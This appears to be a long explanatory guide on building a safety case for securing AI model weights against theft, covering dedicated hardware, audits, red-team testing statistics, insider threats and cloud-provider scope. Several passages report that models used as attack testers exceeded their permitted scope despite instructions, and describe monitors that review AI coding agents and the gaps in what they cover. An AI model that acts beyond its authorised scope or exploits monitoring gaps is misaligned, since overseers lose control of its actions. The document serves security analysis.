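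Choosing a replacement also involves some risk. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate research by Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA. Anthropic said that its method did not break either standard in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in both over the long run. A chip maker that builds ML-DSA permanently into its hardware could face the same problem again in a few years. NSA advises organisations to buy systems with enough processing power and memory for future changes of algorithm, and a reviewer could reasonably ask Larkfield whether its provider's machines have enough of both.

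### Hardware built only to hold weights

Enclaves run on general-purpose chips, alongside many other components that an attacker could exploit. *AI Security Priorities* instead proposes a dedicated device called the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Its very limited interface would accept requests and return answers, with no command for reading out the weights.

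The closest existing product is the hardware security module, which banks and others use to hold cryptographic keys. It performs operations with a key without revealing it. A weight module would do the same with a model's weights, but it would need something close to a full graphics processor inside its enclosure. It would store the weights in memory that could be written only once. Separate memory would handle inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and fixed circuits would keep the weights from leaking into it. Another component would continuously check that the chip was performing only permitted operations, and the device would erase its secrets if it detected tampering.

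Such a device would make parts of the security argument much easier to support. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, so reviewers would have far less software to check for flaws. Its simpler design might also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the device has a stated property, such as never sending weights to its output. That would be much stronger evidence than a review that found no problem. However, the proof would cover only the design, so Larkfield would still need evidence that the factory had built the device to that design.

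No such module is available to buy yet. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against state attackers, and predicts that the complete module will take several years. Existing US standards for tamper-resistant equipment were not explicitly designed for such attackers. The module's designers also have to work out how to update it securely and decide who controls its keys.

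The module would not solve two of Larkfield's problems. Someone could still train an imitation of the model on its answers. Larkfield's claim excludes this risk, but Larkfield would have to address it in its wider safety case. And because the module permits only inference, Larkfield would have to keep the weights somewhere else while it trained the model and researchers experimented on it.

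## What can adversarial testing show that an audit cannot?

Audits and hardware attestation give Larkfield evidence about individual defences. A thief only needs a way around them, so Larkfield also has to learn whether skilled people can find one. In an adversarial test, a company authorises a team to attack its systems and report how far it got. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes such a team as simulating an adversary's attacks to help defenders find effective strategies. On this description, testing is mainly a way to improve defences. A safety case instead uses the results as evidence that real attackers will fail, and a test that is excellent at finding flaws may still be weak evidence that few remain.

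A penetration test is often a search for as many flaws as possible in one system. A red team usually pursues a single objective by any permitted route while the company's defenders carry on with their normal work. Developers use both names loosely, so a reviewer should ask what the testers were trying to achieve.

### How a full test works

Banks have the most developed version of this practice. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Union's central banks followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Both schemes are threat-led, meaning the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each bank. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms chosen by regulators to undergo such tests, generally every three years.

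A TIBER-EU test starts with the bank and its supervisor agreeing on the bank's most important functions, such as settling payments. They also choose "flags", the targets that testers must reach to prove they could disrupt those functions. Threat intelligence specialists then study the bank and write scenarios, each based on the motive and typical methods of one type of attacker. The testers carry out these scenarios on the bank's live systems, for at least twelve weeks under the EU rules. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to real intruders.

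Before the attack, the control team and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which specify which systems are off limits, what the testers may not do (such as threaten staff), and who can stop the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they don't spend the whole test on the outermost defences. Afterwards, the testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs. The supervisor confirms that the bank ran the test properly but doesn't issue a pass or a fail.

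For Larkfield, the flag could be a dummy file with the same size, format and permissions as the model. By stealing it, the testers could prove that they can steal the weights, and no one would have to make another copy of the real ones. Most of the starting conditions can come from RAND's SL3 benchmark, which calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials so that it can imitate an insider. The team can also request any further access that would help it test another part of the system. RAND wants the testers to attack each independent security layer separately, and it counts the failure of one layer as a failure of the system's security.

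Testing Larkfield's own claim, that it will block an attack or detect it in time, requires a more detailed score. Under the egress limits described earlier, a thief who controlled every researcher's account would still need two months to take a tenth of the model. Suppose the testers reach the dummy file in week five and the security staff throw them out in week seven. The layer that should have kept them away from the file has failed, but Larkfield has still prevented the theft. The testers should record when they reached each stage, when anyone noticed, and how much data they had taken by then.

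If an AI developer copied the banks' scheme, its tests would lack some of what makes the banks' tests credible. Few thefts of weights are known, so testers would have little on which to base their scenarios. A bank's supervisor follows the test from the choice of objective to the final report, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its own testers, sets their scope and decides what to publish.

### What developers have disclosed

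Developers have published very little about tests aimed at their weights. OpenAI gives no results for its red teaming, and Anthropic's February 2026 appendix on weight security doesn't describe any adversarial tests. Anthropic may well run such tests, but outsiders can't take them into account based on the appendix.

The same risk report does include adversarial tests of other safeguards. Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways past its misuse filters, and it measured how often an AI supervisor detected staged misbehaviour by its coding agents. The supervisor detected 91 percent of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 attacks in a set from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and all five attacks that staff had made by editing real transcripts. Anthropic says a determined attacker would repeatedly revise an attack to get past a monitor, and that staff had not done this with those five.

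Developers have a good reason to keep the details of a successful attack secret, since they would help thieves. The conditions of the test are less sensitive. A developer could disclose how many people attacked, for how long, and from what starting point, along with whether they reached the flag. Readers could then judge which class of attacker the result applies to. They can't judge that from a security rating that outsiders compile without internal access.

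### How an attack can succeed after a clean audit

Suppose Larkfield passes an audit of all its controls and then hires six testers for fourteen weeks. The testers start with an ordinary employee's laptop and login but no permission to use the weights. In week ten they copy 100 gigabytes of the dummy file to a computer outside the company. The table shows how they got around controls that the auditor had correctly passed.

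| Control | What the auditor confirmed | How the testers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | All 1,000 grants of access to staff had a second approver | They took over the software that installs updates, which has permanent access as a documented exception |
| Network segmentation | Office laptops cannot connect to the research servers | The update software can connect, because it has to install updates there |
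| Egress limits | The limit held in a trial transfer from a researcher's account | They added the file to the nightly backup, which has no limit, and collected it from the less protected backup store |
| Central monitoring | Staff respond to alerts within an hour | An analyst responded in 20 minutes and dismissed the alert as routine maintenance |

The auditor made no mistakes. Each control matched Larkfield's description of it, and each exception had a sensible reason. But nobody had asked what an attacker could do by combining the exceptions. A very thorough auditor might have traced everything the update software could reach, but a standard audit doesn't require this. The testers found the connection because they had an objective and kept looking for the next step towards it.

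But the test was far narrower than the audit. The auditor examined every control and a full year of approvals. The testers used perhaps three of the roughly 30 attack vectors on RAND's list that OC3 attackers could use, and they attacked the system as it was during those fourteen weeks. Their success doesn't show whether a criminal group could bribe an engineer or get in through the cloud provider. They may also have stopped looking for other routes once this one worked, so Larkfield should pay them to keep looking.

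### What ten failed attacks show

A successful test proves that a route to the weights exists, but a failed test is harder to interpret because the testers may have missed a route that a thief would find.

The most optimistic calculation treats each test as an independent campaign with the same probability of success, *p*. The chance that *n* campaigns all fail is then *(1 − p)^n*. Setting this chance equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate after *n* failures, *1 − 0.05^(1/n)*. For ten failed campaigns, the bound is about 26 percent. If the true rate were any higher, ten failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

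Larkfield's top claim covers a year, during which Larkfield may face several attacks. The last column of the table assumes five independent OC3 operations, each with a probability of success equal to the upper bound.

| Failed campaigns | Upper bound for one operation | Chance of at least one theft in a year with five operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% |
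| 59 | 5% | 22% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,491 | 0.2% | 1% |

Ten failed campaigns in a row are compatible with a 78 percent chance of theft within the year. To support Larkfield's limit of 1 percent from tests alone, the company would need nearly 1,500 failed campaigns. Even 299 campaigns of three months each would take 75 years if Larkfield ran them one after another. They would cost $299 million at $1 million each, the most that RAND's definition allows an OC3 operation.

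The true rate could be much lower than the bound. Larkfield can argue that it is, but most of the evidence would then come from the design of its defences and its audit results. The same calculation applies to Anthropic's AI supervisor. Catching five attacks out of five leaves a miss rate of up to 45 percent plausible, while catching 37 out of 37 lowers the bound to about 8 percent.

Real campaigns are also not independent. Testers from one company share tools, training and habits, and often read the previous team's report before they start. If they overlooked the update software the first time, they will probably overlook it again. Suppose Larkfield's ten campaigns came from three companies, each repeating its own approach. In the worst case, Larkfield has only three independent results, and the bound rises from 26 to 63 percent. The system also changes between campaigns, so a campaign that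 failed two years ago may have tested defences that no longer exist.

Even a perfect series of independent campaigns would bound the success rate only for attackers like the testers. Professional testers obey the law, so they don't extort employees or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test. They also don't spend two years getting a friend hired. An OC3 group might do any of these things, and the formula doesn't account for that.

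### Can testers stand in for a state?

The gap between testers and attackers is much wider when the attacker is a state. Six testers working for fourteen weeks put in 84 person-weeks. An OC4 operation can have 100 people working for a year, which is about 5,200 person-weeks, or roughly 60 times as much. State attackers also start with legal cover and infrastructure that Larkfield can't buy for its testers.

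Larkfield can make up for some of this by giving the testers a better starting position. If a state could probably use a zero-day to take over a research server, the control team can give the testers that server and see what they do next. RAND's SL4 benchmark takes this approach. In one of its tests, a team starts on the server that stores the weights and looks for creative ways to get data out. In another, software placed inside the protected environment continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet. If testers fail from a position this strong, that is better evidence about OC4 attackers than if they fail after starting with a phishing email, because they have skipped the stages where a state's resources help most.

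This method works only for advantages that the control team thinks to give the testers, and the team can't give them methods that only attackers know. RAND therefore also requires an SL4 test team to have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and at SL5 it requires the developer to search for zero-days itself.

Government agencies could provide more realistic testers. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that they test developers' defences, because they have offensive capabilities and threat intelligence that private teams lack. But an agency would have reasons to hold back its best methods, since RAND notes that using a valuable flaw risks exposing it, which could spoil other operations that depend on it. If the agency's team failed to break in, Larkfield might not know whether the team had used those methods. Secrecy rules might also prevent Larkfield from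 describing the test in its safety case.

Private testers would also benefit from clearer standards. *AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for top-tier red teaming as the second most cost-effective of its proposals. Three of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to frontier developers and, as the paper discloses, could profit from this recommendation. The recommendation still seems right, because a developer can currently say it hired a red team without meeting any minimum for the team's skill, time or access.

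For now, a well-funded test can reasonably represent the computer-based part of an OC3 operation. If the testers are given a strong starting position, it can also represent some stages of an OC4 operation. Claims about OC5 attackers have to rest almost entirely on the system's design.

### AI systems as testers

AI systems are making some of these tests far cheaper. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated corporate network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429.

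AISI had spent five months on the network, called Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak route planted for the models to find, but this one did not. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. This makes them more useful as testers than a scanner that only checks for known flaws.

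The result has several limits. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so customers using the public versions would get less help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team watching and responding, and no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The runs are strong evidence that these models can find a route through a fairly well-defended network, but they don't show whether the models could finish before someone noticed. The error also shows a limit of design reviews, since experts had reviewed the plan and the finished network still differed from it.

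AI testers may be weak at staying hidden. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 percent on individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 percent on evasion, about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Larkfield would still want human testers to find out whether its staff can detect a careful intruder. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, but it is a reason to treat a failed attack by the same model as limited evidence of security.

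At $168 a run, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 instead of $299 million. Putting *n* = 299 into the formula would be a mistake, however, because runs of one model are probably even less independent than campaigns by one company. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, which showed much more about the model's ability than about the network's security. If it had made 12 attempts, the formula would give an upper bound of 22 percent on the success rate, yet GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into the same network in 12 out of 12 attempts.

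Cheap runs are better used to test more widely and more often. Larkfield could start AI testers from every type of employee account and repeat the tests whenever it changes its software, which matters because attackers will have similar models. It could also try them on systems that human teams rarely have time to examine. AISI did something similar with a staging copy of its own research platform. In a two-week sprint, its staff and several frontier models found an unknown configuration error that let an attacker impersonate other users. At Larkfield, a flaw like that could let one person act as both approvers without leaving any sign in the approval log. AI testers are of little use, though, for testing locks, guards or an engineer's resistance to a bribe.

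AI testers also need stricter rules of engagement than people do. In a 2026 exercise, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on. Some of the models went beyond the permitted scope, even though the instructions had named several systems as out of bounds. OpenAI counted 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. If an AI tester exceeded its scope at Larkfield, it might copy the real weights to the internet and cause the theft that the test was meant to prevent. Larkfield should therefore enforce the limits with technical barriers as well as instructions. Blocking internet access would make the test less realistic, because the tester couldn't fully test the routes out of the network.

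### Combining the two kinds of evidence

For every attack vector in scope, Larkfield's case should have audit evidence that the control operates on all the systems that hold weights, throughout the period of the claim. For the vectors a thief would most likely choose, it should also have a test in which capable people attacked the control and failed. If a control has only been audited, the case may say that it operates as described, but whether it would stop an OC3 attacker remains an assumption. If a control has only been tested, the case should limit its claim to the systems, dates and starting access that the test covered.

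When an audit and a test conflict, Larkfield should believe whichever found the problem. If the auditor passes every control but the testers still steal the dummy file, the sub-claim that the controls work is false. If the testers fail but the auditor finds 40 servers without any access logs, the missing logs are still a problem, since the testers may never have found those servers. A clean result shows only that one search, with limited time and methods, found nothing, so it cannot disprove a problem that the other search found.

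A successful test doesn't always defeat the top claim. If the control team gave the testers an administrator's account that no OC3 attacker could plausibly obtain, their success shows that the remaining layers are weak, but an OC3 group might never reach those layers. Larkfield should decide before the test which leg-ups fall within the claim, because afterwards it will be tempted to call any embarrassing one unrealistic. After repairing the flaw, it should look for the same mistake elsewhere, have the testers try again, and reset its count of failed campaigns to zero.

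## How does the case deal with insiders?

Larkfield's testers can imitate a burglar or a hacker, but they can't bribe an engineer or threaten her family. An auditor can check that every request has two approvals, but can't tell from them whether the two people were working together. Yet 50 researchers at Larkfield have approved accounts, and RAND expects developers to stop insiders starting at SL3. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence about people who already have a badge and a password.

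### Kinds of insider

Insiders help steal weights for different reasons, and some have powerful help themselves. RAND's classes rank operations by capability, not motive, so an engineer who takes a bribe could be part of an OC3 or an OC5 operation, depending on who pays her.

| Kind of insider | Example at Larkfield | Place in RAND's scheme | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | A researcher copies the weights to an unmonitored server to save time | No class of its own, because the copy helps attackers of every class | Research tools that cannot copy the weights |
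| Disgruntled | An engineer who expects to lose his job tries to take a copy with him | OC3 | Least privilege and two-party approval |
| Bribed or coerced | Someone pays off an administrator's debts in return for her login | OC3 if a criminal group pays; OC4 or OC5 if a state does | Two-party approval and monitoring |
| Planted | An intelligence service gets its own officer hired | OC4 or OC5 | Vetting, then the same limits as for everyone else |

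Larkfield's claim covers only OC3, so it covers the administrator if criminals bribed her but not if a foreign state did. Larkfield may never find out who bribed her. It is safer to design the same controls for both cases, and to use the distinction only when estimating how likely an attempt is.

### What vetting can prove

Vetting means checking people's identity, history and circumstances before giving them access. Stricter programmes repeat the checks every few years. Vetting works best against planted insiders, who usually have to lie about something, and much less well against people whose troubles begin after they are hired.

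Planted applicants are a problem for developers. In a stock market filing quoted in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic says that people using false identities have sought jobs at the company and that it expects more of them. It also warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Anthropic has evidently caught some false applicants, but we can't tell from this how many it missed.

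Larkfield could estimate its own miss rate by paying an outside firm to submit ten job applications with invented histories and counting how many lead to an offer. If two do, the result would suggest that its checks miss roughly a fifth of fakes of that quality. An intelligence service can build a better false identity than a private firm legally can, so the result would support a claim about criminals more than one about states.

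A developer's vetting programme can also leave out people hired by other companies. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 contractors who rated its models' answers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors' checks could not have stopped even the lowest tier of weapon-maker in its threat model, and that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got hired at one of the vendors. This concerns access to models rather than weights, but reviewers should still ask who vetted the contractors if a developer says only that it vets its staff.

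Developers have also begun to hire former intelligence and counterintelligence officers. According to Constantin's summary, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, had already joined in August 2025.

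These appointments are good evidence that the companies take the threat seriously and are spending money on it, but weak evidence that an insider would fail, since an experienced investigator with little data or authority may achieve little. A safety case would need to describe what the investigators have done, such as how many cases they opened, what prompted each one, and how long the suspicious behaviour had gone on before they opened it.

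### Access, approval and monitoring

Least privilege means that people get only the access their work requires, and only for as long as they need it. The same article reports that Meta applies a physical version of this rule to its Superintelligence Lab, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Least privilege produces unusually clear evidence, because Larkfield can count the people who could reach the weights and show the number falling. The count should come from the permission system, because a list that managers keep by hand can omit people who changed teams but kept their old access. Larkfield could also report how many people with permission used it in the past three months, since unused access adds risk for no benefit.

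Two-party approval limits what a lone insider can do with the access that remains, but Larkfield can't tell from the logs whether the second person was honest or paying attention. It can test attention by having a few trusted employees submit requests with poor reasons. If approvers accept nine out of ten of these, the control is close to worthless, even though its audit record would be perfect. Honesty is harder to test, and the argument about collusion below depends on approvers being honest.

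Behavioural monitoring looks for signs that someone's behaviour has changed, such as logging in at odd hours or searching for files unrelated to their job. Its main weakness is that most of its alarms will be false, because dishonest employees are rare. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent working weeks, Larkfield's 50 researchers would produce 26 false alarms a year. If each researcher has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, Larkfield would expect one real case every 20 years. Its analysts would then deal with about 520 false alarms for each real case, and might well dismiss the real one too. Larkfield should therefore stage cases without telling the analysts, and measure both how often the software raises an alarm and how often the analysts act on it.

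Coverage gaps matter more for insiders than for outsiders, because insiders may know where the gaps are. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a fairly small minority of its employees had opted out of the automated supervisor that reviews AI coding agents, for reasons such as working with private user data. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use still did not cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters. This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving AI rather than thieves, but an employee could use an agent to look for a way to reach the weights, and would have good reason to do so where the agent was not monitored.

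Speed of containment is the other thing to measure. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide to AI agents for security chiefs, cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. That would be fast enough against one Larkfield researcher who kept within the monthly data quota, who would need more than eight years to take a tenth of the model. It would be slightly too slow against someone who controlled all 50 accounts and could take that much in two months, and far too slow against an administrator who could switch the quota off.

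### The theft of Google's trade secrets

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence at his trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. They described Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them together, and its networking hardware. The department's account doesn't mention model weights.

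During this time Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

According to The Hacker News (2026), prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. They also accused him of getting a colleague to scan his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work while he was in China. Larkfield would therefore need to compare a badge log with something else, such as the location of the person's laptop, before using it as evidence of where that person was.

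A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government. The judge upheld the theft counts. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network and that he is appealing.

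The Ding case shows that even a clumsy insider can keep working at a company long after the theft begins. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding still worked at Google about 19 months after the first uploads. A more careful thief might have stayed longer.

Ding's theft is weaker evidence about weights, because documents are much smaller. Two thousand pages would probably fit within the 1 gigabyte that one Larkfield researcher may take out in a month, but a useful part of the model would not. Larkfield can reasonably argue that its egress limit would have stopped someone from stealing weights by Ding's method, but not that it would have protected the techniques behind the model, which its claim does not cover.

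The acquittal also suggests that a policy covering ordinary dishonest employees but excluding those working for a state may be impossible to check, even after a theft. Ding doesn't fit neatly into the four usual kinds of insider, because he seems to have acted mainly out of ambition for his own business. Prosecutors argued that he meant to help the Chinese state, but MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge, who saw no sign in the trial evidence that the people Ding worked with in China had links to the state. An FBI investigation and an 11-day trial did not establish a state connection, so a developer is unlikely to establish one quickly.

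### What two-party approval does to the odds

Two-party approval should make theft by insiders much rarer, because a thief needs an accomplice. To estimate how much rarer, suppose each of *n* people with access independently has probability *p* of being compromised during a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is *1 − (1 − p)^n*. Subtracting the chance that exactly one is compromised, *np(1 − p)^(n−1)*, gives the chance that at least two are.

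Nobody has measured *p* for AI developers. The table uses 0.1 percent, or one person in a thousand each year.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 71% |

If any one of Larkfield's 50 researchers could take the weights alone, the 4.9 percent chance that someone is compromised would be nearly five times the 1 percent limit in the top claim. With two-party approval, an attacker would need two compromised researchers. The chance of that is 0.12 percent, which leaves most of the limit for other kinds of attack. Reducing the number of people from 100 to 20 also makes a compromised individual about 5 times less likely and a compromised pair about 25 times less likely.

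Two-party approval hardly helps when 2,500 people are on the list. Larkfield would have to assume that in most years two of them were dishonest, and rely on something other than the approval rule to keep those two from the weights.

The figures are also very sensitive to *p*. If *p* were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least two of 100 people are compromised would rise from 0.5 to 26 percent. A reviewer should ask for the reasoning behind *p* before giving the result any weight.

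The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. A recruiter who has bribed one engineer and discovers that she needs a second approver will look for one, and the engineer can suggest which colleague is short of money. Suppose a recruiter who already has one person has a one in five chance of recruiting another. The probability of a compromised pair among Larkfield's 50 researchers is then about 1 percent (4.9 percent times one fifth). That is eight times the figure calculated by assuming independence, and it uses up Larkfield's entire limit.

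Employees might turn dishonest together even if no one recruits them. A round of layoffs can anger dozens of people at once. Several colleagues might come to believe the model should be public and encourage each other to release it.

The risk also grows over time, because a compromised employee may stay for years without doing anything. If 100 people stay for five years and nobody catches the compromised ones, the chance that at least two are compromised by the end is about 9 percent, even if each person is compromised independently of the others. The yearly figure of 0.5 percent holds only if Larkfield starts each year with no compromised employees.

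Larkfield can recover some of the benefit by making it hard for accomplices to approve each other's requests. If the software picks the approver at random from the other 49 researchers, a dishonest requester has about a 2 percent chance of getting a particular accomplice. She can withdraw the request and try again, but dozens of withdrawn requests would be easy to notice. Larkfield could also require the approver to come from another team, since a recruiter will find it harder to reach two people who don't know each other. Neither rule helps if an honest approver accepts a false but plausible reason for the request.

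### Who counts as an insider?

The calculation so far assumes that Larkfield knows how many insiders it has. That number depends on whether contractors and the cloud provider's staff count, and an incident at Anthropic shows why whether they do isn't obvious.

In April 2026, as described earlier, a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a stolen API key to reach Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. The Next Web reports that this route gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Press coverage from that month probably concerns the same incident. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private chat group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one member was a contractor. The Next Web wrote that the group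 proved this to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

The contractors were not Anthropic's employees, but they were insiders in the ordinary security sense, because they misused their legitimate access to one of the company's systems to reach another. Anthropic later concluded that nobody had taken weights. This suggests that its separation between using a model and copying one held, though it isn't known whether the contractors tried to get past it.

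The same ambiguity had already caused a public argument over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. On 14 May 2025, in the month it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from that standard. Like the later risk report, the policy defined a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It still promised a high degree of protection against most other attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and "corporate espionage teams".

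Six months later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have corporate espionage teams, and that the policy made no exception for them. Claude was available in so many of these companies' cloud regions that its weights had to be in many of their ordinary data centres. A senior executive who wanted the weights could order staff to let a team in, alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Habryka argued that a competent team with unlimited physical access to a running server could read the weights out of it.

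He thought such an attempt unlikely and did not call Anthropic's choice reckless. He complained that the company had promised something it could not deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant the providers could not extract the weights even if their top executives wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May revision dealt with the concern.

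Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also said that the revision put this threat out of scope. He considered people at a cloud provider with access to the relevant systems to be insiders, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support him. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against no matter who employs them, so it made sense to group them together. He was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists getting the weights, and he doubted that any cloud company had a team whose job was to steal from its partners.

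Karnofsky also searched RAND's report for the word "insider". He found a passage that describes insider threats as "e.g., company employees", which implies that other people can count too. But he acknowledged that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere else. RAND's scheme therefore doesn't settle whether people other than employees count as insiders.

Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the policy Karnofsky's way. He and the people he asked had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean about 50 to 100 people, whereas he thought Karnofsky's definition would include 2,000 to 3,000. Both numbers are Habryka's guesses. Karnofsky disputed the larger one. He said he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that there would be fewer insiders outside the company than within it.

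The disagreement about numbers was partly about the word "access". A technician can have access to a server that runs Claude without permission to touch the weights on it. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. Habryka replied that this revived his original objection, because most of the executives and data-centre managers he was worried about would have no such authorisation and so would not be excluded.

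By the end of the exchange there were three readings of the same exclusion, with different results for the people at a cloud provider.

| Person | "Insider" means Anthropic's own staff | "Insider" includes anyone with access to the systems | "Insider" includes only those authorised to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher who can request the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
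| Anthropic office worker with no such access | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cloud technician who services the servers | Covered | Excluded | Covered, unless authorised |
| Cloud executive who can order others to open them | Covered | Excluded | Covered, unless authorised |

Habryka had the better argument about the wording. The policy's list of attackers in scope referred to "internal employees", and a different part of the document dealt with partners' data centres. It would be odd to promise protection from corporate espionage while excluding, without saying so, the companies with the easiest access. He had less direct evidence for his claim that extraction would be easy, mainly that Anthropic's paper on confidential computing recommended protections most data centres lacked. One critic cited Amazon's hardware protections against its own operators, which make the claim less certain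 for Amazon than for the others.

Karnofsky was right that theft by a cloud company mattered little for the misuse Anthropic was then trying to prevent. A cloud company that stole a model to compete with Anthropic would want to keep the weights secret, so the theft would not help a terrorist get them. This is a good reason to leave such a company out of scope, but the policy should have said that it was excluded. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

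In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated the definition based on access to systems and again listed corporate espionage among the threats it protects against, but still didn't state whether a provider's staff are insiders.

Another participant pointed out a problem that arises under all three readings. Criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If a large share of the technical staff can request the weights, a developer that can't stop those employees from stealing them may also be unable to stop a criminal who has taken over one of their accounts. A developer that excludes insiders therefore still has to show that its controls would work against someone with an insider's login. A physical security key and an approved laptop make that login harder to misuse from outside, but they don't protect against an employee who is being blackmailed.

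Larkfield's claim has the same ambiguity, because it names the provider's two data centres but not the people who work in them. The simplest fix is to replace "insider" with a list of groups: Larkfield's researchers, its contractors, and the provider's technicians, administrators and executives. For each group, the case should give the number of people, what they can access, and whether the claim covers them.

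The case has to treat executives separately because the collusion calculation doesn't apply to them. An executive who can give orders to both the technician and the person who checks the technician's work can, in effect, compromise both at once. Requiring more approvals inside the provider would add little. Larkfield would need either hardware that the provider's staff can't override or an explicit statement, signed by its risk owner, that the case doesn't cover executives.

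## Why is protection against nation-state attackers still mostly aspirational?

Larkfield's claim extends only to OC3, so it doesn't cover the operations of leading intelligence services. Real developers have reached about the same level. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports that security reviews classified both companies at or just below level three.

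To protect its weights against nation-state attackers, a developer has to build defences, most of which nobody sells yet. It also has to show that they would stop attackers whose methods it doesn't know. Money and a few years of preparation would help a great deal with building the defences, but much less with showing that they work.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

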